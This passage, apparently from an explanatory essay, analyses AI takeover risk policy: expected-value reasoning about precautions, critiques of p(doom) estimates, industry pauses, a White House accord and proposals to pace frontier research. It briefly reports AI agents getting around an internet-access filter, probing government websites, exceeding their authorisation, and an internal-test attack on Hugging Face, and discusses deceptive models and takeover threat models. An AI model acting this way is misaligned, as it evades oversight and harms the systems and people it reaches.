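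A worldwide halt to AI development is different because the three people in the table would disagree about it. Suppose it would remove 80 percent of the risk and cost a year of world output, which is 1 percent of the loss. The halt would be worth 0.08 percent of the loss to the person in the top row, 0.8 percent to the person in the middle and 12 percent to the person at the bottom, so only the third should support it. The break-even probability is 1.25 percent, so the person in the middle might change sides if the halt cost slightly less.

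People can avoid a lot of argument about p(doom) by first working out how high it must be to justify a given measure. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter, who was studying AI risk for a doctorate, recommended this order because people in policy care about p(doom) only when it affects a decision. If a measure is justified at any probability above 1.25 percent, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 10 or 20 percent.

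### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates, though they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They say forecasters can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or an appeal to trust their own judgement, and that none of these works for existential risk from AI.

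Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Astronomers can rely partly on theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They use the thousands of small impacts they have observed to estimate roughly how often a large one should occur, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Expert judgement is another method, but judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

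A forecaster's good track record also doesn't help much in judging her estimates of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. She therefore overestimates the probability of any disaster less likely than that, sometimes enormously. If the two forecast different events, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse using one common scoring method, and around a trillion using another. If they answered the same questions, it would probably still take about 100,000, more than anyone will ever answer.

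The scoring method that needs 100 million forecasts also penalizes forecasts that are too low. Anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. It is safer for an unsure forecaster to choose a high number, so Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are inflated.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on guesses about existential risk, because a state shouldn't limit people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also do some good if it is high. The reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently predict that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about something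 that has never happened.

They answer part of this by arguing that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others. That seems right when people risk only their own lives, but AI companies would be risking everyone's. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to show that it is safe, rather than leaving its neighbours to prove that it will melt down.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates can't support fine distinctions. A government that spent 3 percent of some huge sum because a survey estimated the probability at 15 percent would be treating that estimate as more precise than it is. But the audits in the example are worth their cost at any probability above about 0.09 percent, so a government can decide on them without knowing the exact figure. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a Georgetown University paper, Lohn (2026) takes a middle position. He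 accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but says policymakers can also handle uncertainty without asking for a probability.

Estimating *r* may be even harder than estimating *p*. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that with asteroids, we can ask what would happen if people did nothing. With AI, there's no danger unless people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway, so it isn't clear what "doing nothing" means. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a related objection to treating AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends mostly on how carefully people build it. The rule can still be useful, but this means *p* isn't a fact about nature that anyone can look up.

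### Tiny chances of vast losses

The rule gives strange answers when the loss has no limit. Suppose someone estimates that 10 million billion people might ever live. A measure that removes a fifth of a one-in-a-billion risk would then save 2 million lives on average, and almost any expense would seem justified. Anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster could use the rule to demand the whole government budget to prevent it.

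Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God even if his existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of thinking strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

The case for precautions doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives, though some people do argue that way. About 8 billion people are alive now. At a 1 percent risk of extinction, a measure that removed a fifth of the risk would save 16 million of them on average, without counting anyone unborn. Most researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave estimates well above one in a billion. The argument resembles Pascal's wager only when someone's estimate is so small that it could just as easily count against the measure, for example because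 the measure has an equally tiny chance of causing the disaster.

### Precautions that create new risks

A measure can reduce one danger and increase another. Suppose a new agency that licenses AI models would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth, but add a 0.5 percent chance that a government uses the agency to rule forever. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally bad. If someone puts the takeover risk at 15 percent, the agency removes 3 percentage points of risk and adds 0.5, so it still makes the world safer overall. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 1 percent should oppose the agency even if it costs nothing, because it removes only 0.2 points and adds 0.5.

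China is the most common example. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, China might build the most powerful systems first, with whatever safeguards its companies chose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back finished models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead, but probably not eliminate it.

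These estimates could easily be wrong, because nobody has tried such a slowdown, and it's hard to separate what Chinese companies copied from what they would have found anyway. But they are a reasonable answer to the common assumption that China gains the full length of any American delay.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Waiting for better evidence can also be a mistake. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may have too little time to respond. According to The Korea Times, the report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous", so clear proof may not come soon.

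Suppose it takes three years to develop a reliable test for deceptive models, and everyone becomes convinced of the danger one year before the first model that could take over is built. If a government waited until then to fund the work, the test would be ready two years after that model was built.

Acting too early can also waste effort. Amodei thinks the six-month pause that Musk and others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act as agents or deceive people in any serious way. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models have many of the faults that researchers need to understand, so an extra year or two would now be very useful. If he's right, a delay that had a low *r* in 2023 would have a much higher one now.

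One way to deal with the dilemma is to prepare to slow AI development without slowing it yet. Preparing is much less disruptive than halting, and little is lost if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Employees of the leading AI companies asked for roughly this in July 2026.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short public statement from people at the companies building the most advanced AI. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Its single request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that research. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and the list later grew to 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark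 of Anthropic and Amodei.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. That probably helped it attract signatures. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter, described in the AI Safety Newsletter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed it, but a ban makes sense only to people who think the risk is fairly high or the benefits of superintelligence fairly low.

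The letter also says that worried companies keep going because each company, and each country, is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each would do best by racing while the other slowed down. Whatever the other company does, each is better off racing, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both slowed down. A binding agreement would solve this, but only if each company could check that the other was keeping to it.

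Not everyone believes the companies want such an agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's pauses

Amodei published his own plan on 12 September, in the essay that also predicted a possible takeover of the internet. It has three steps:

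1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements might break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify it.

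Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and let others confirm it, not halting training. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Endorsements require no sacrifice, so it's better to look at what the companies gave up. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it announced a broader pause, which covered most training and testing of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this decision to an agent that had got around a filter on its internet access, while the Associated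 Press linked the decision to agents that had probed American government websites.

OpenAI then dropped its plan for an October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had really hurt its competitive position.

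These pauses are more convincing than statements because OpenAI lost time while its competitors kept working. But they were short, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. By 6 October a GPT-6 Astra agent was doing coding work inside the company, so the September pause either ended quickly or didn't cover every powerful model. OpenAI also paused only after its agents had caused trouble. A company that pauses after each incident will learn from small failures, as Carlsmith expects, but it has no protection against a first failure too big to recover from.

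### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology executives signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign.

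The agreement fits on one page. Each company should monitor what its models can do, including whether they hack into systems they weren't meant to enter. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works. A board committee should receive both sets of findings and make sure the problems get fixed.

The accord creates no new law, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, and doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing. A company could hire a friendly auditor, choose easy tests and still say it had complied. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

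Still, the accord illustrates the rule well. Four days before the signing, Musk's estimate of the risk, 10 to 20 percent, and Huang's, zero, were both on record, and both men signed. The accord required little enough that either of them could accept it. By the rule, someone who believes the risk is zero should spend nothing to reduce it, but audits have other benefits. They might catch a model that hacks a customer, which would be bad for business even if no AI ever takes over.

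A measure may also be easy to adopt because it changes very little. If companies already did most of what they agreed to in the accord, it removed hardly any risk. The companies also promised to meet regularly, which could make the accord more useful if the meetings produce common standards that Congress later turns into law.

### Why Huang and Trump reject a slowdown

Huang told CBS News in September that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that he called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific. He wants companies to develop AI as fast as they can, provided they don't release unsafe products, according to the Turkish news report *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı* from TRT Haber. He also thinks existing laws are sufficient.

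Huang explained his reasoning more fully at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, which the Vietnamese site Soha covers in *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*. He distinguished real faults, which engineers can investigate and fix, from scenarios about the end of civilisation, which he thinks have no scientific basis. He said earlier alarming forecasts had failed, such as claims that AI would replace radiologists and soon write 90 percent of software. He described AI self-improvement as a set of familiar engineering methods, which companies use internally and keep separate from the products they release.

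The forecast about radiologists is a fair example of overconfidence. The one about software is a weaker example, because Claude has already passed that share at Anthropic, though that's one company and not the whole industry. Failed forecasts about jobs are also weak evidence about whether an AI could take control.

Huang's distinction between internal work and released products is the weakest part of his case. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so checks before release couldn't have stopped it. The isolated test environments and independent audits he prefers would help prevent such attacks, and his support for them puts him closer to Amodei in practice than his language suggests.

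Huang's certainty is also hard to defend, though he limited it to 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such probabilities are unreliable applies to zero as much as to 10 percent. In August, a few weeks before the CBS interview, Huang said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). That advice doesn't contradict his later estimate, but it suggests he thinks losing some control is possible.

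Huang suggested that people calling for a slowdown had ulterior motives, as the headline of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, indicates. Both he and they may have such motives. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a “0% chance”* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on Nvidia's chips. A slowdown would probably reduce how many they buy.

Trump called Huang during the Los Angeles event and told the audience that robots and AI wouldn't take over the world, and that whoever won the AI race would win everything. He also expects data centres to bring jobs and investment for the next 25 years. On other occasions he has called the fear of uncontrolled AI a sick conspiracy and said a slowdown would help China, although he accepts that some regulation is necessary.

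He gave no reason for thinking that a takeover can't happen. His argument about China is about the downside of precautions, and someone who believed in the danger could share it. But the argument assumes that the winner will control the AI it builds. If nobody can control that AI, winning the race is no advantage. His own government had already held back some models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

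### Part 2 and the six-week delay

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. It proposes that American law should contain five things, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

- Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
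- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block unacceptable ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- After a big advance, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.
- More capable models would have to meet stricter safety standards.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control. The wait would have little effect on slow progress but a large effect on very fast progress. If a company took ten months to produce each new generation of AI, a 75-day wait would add about a quarter to that time. If automated research cut the ten months to one, the same wait would raise the total to three and a half months. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

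Anthropic is trying a shorter pause. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making the next one more capable, though safety research can continue. It has also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

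Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses because it didn't follow an accident. It sets Anthropic back, but only to a limited extent. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement, so it could afford to wait.

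Not every company slowed down. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. If Anthropic waits while Google doesn't, the world may gain very little time. Amodei says only a law would make every company comply.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that it would constrain companies effectively. He thinks a company that wanted to could satisfy the rules on risk reports without making anything safer. He also says that evaluators haven't fully received the promised employee-like access, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

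Mowshowitz's other objection is about whether to slow AI development or stop it. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he believes people can build AI safely, or how he would find out in time that he was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite halt if every country, including China, took part.
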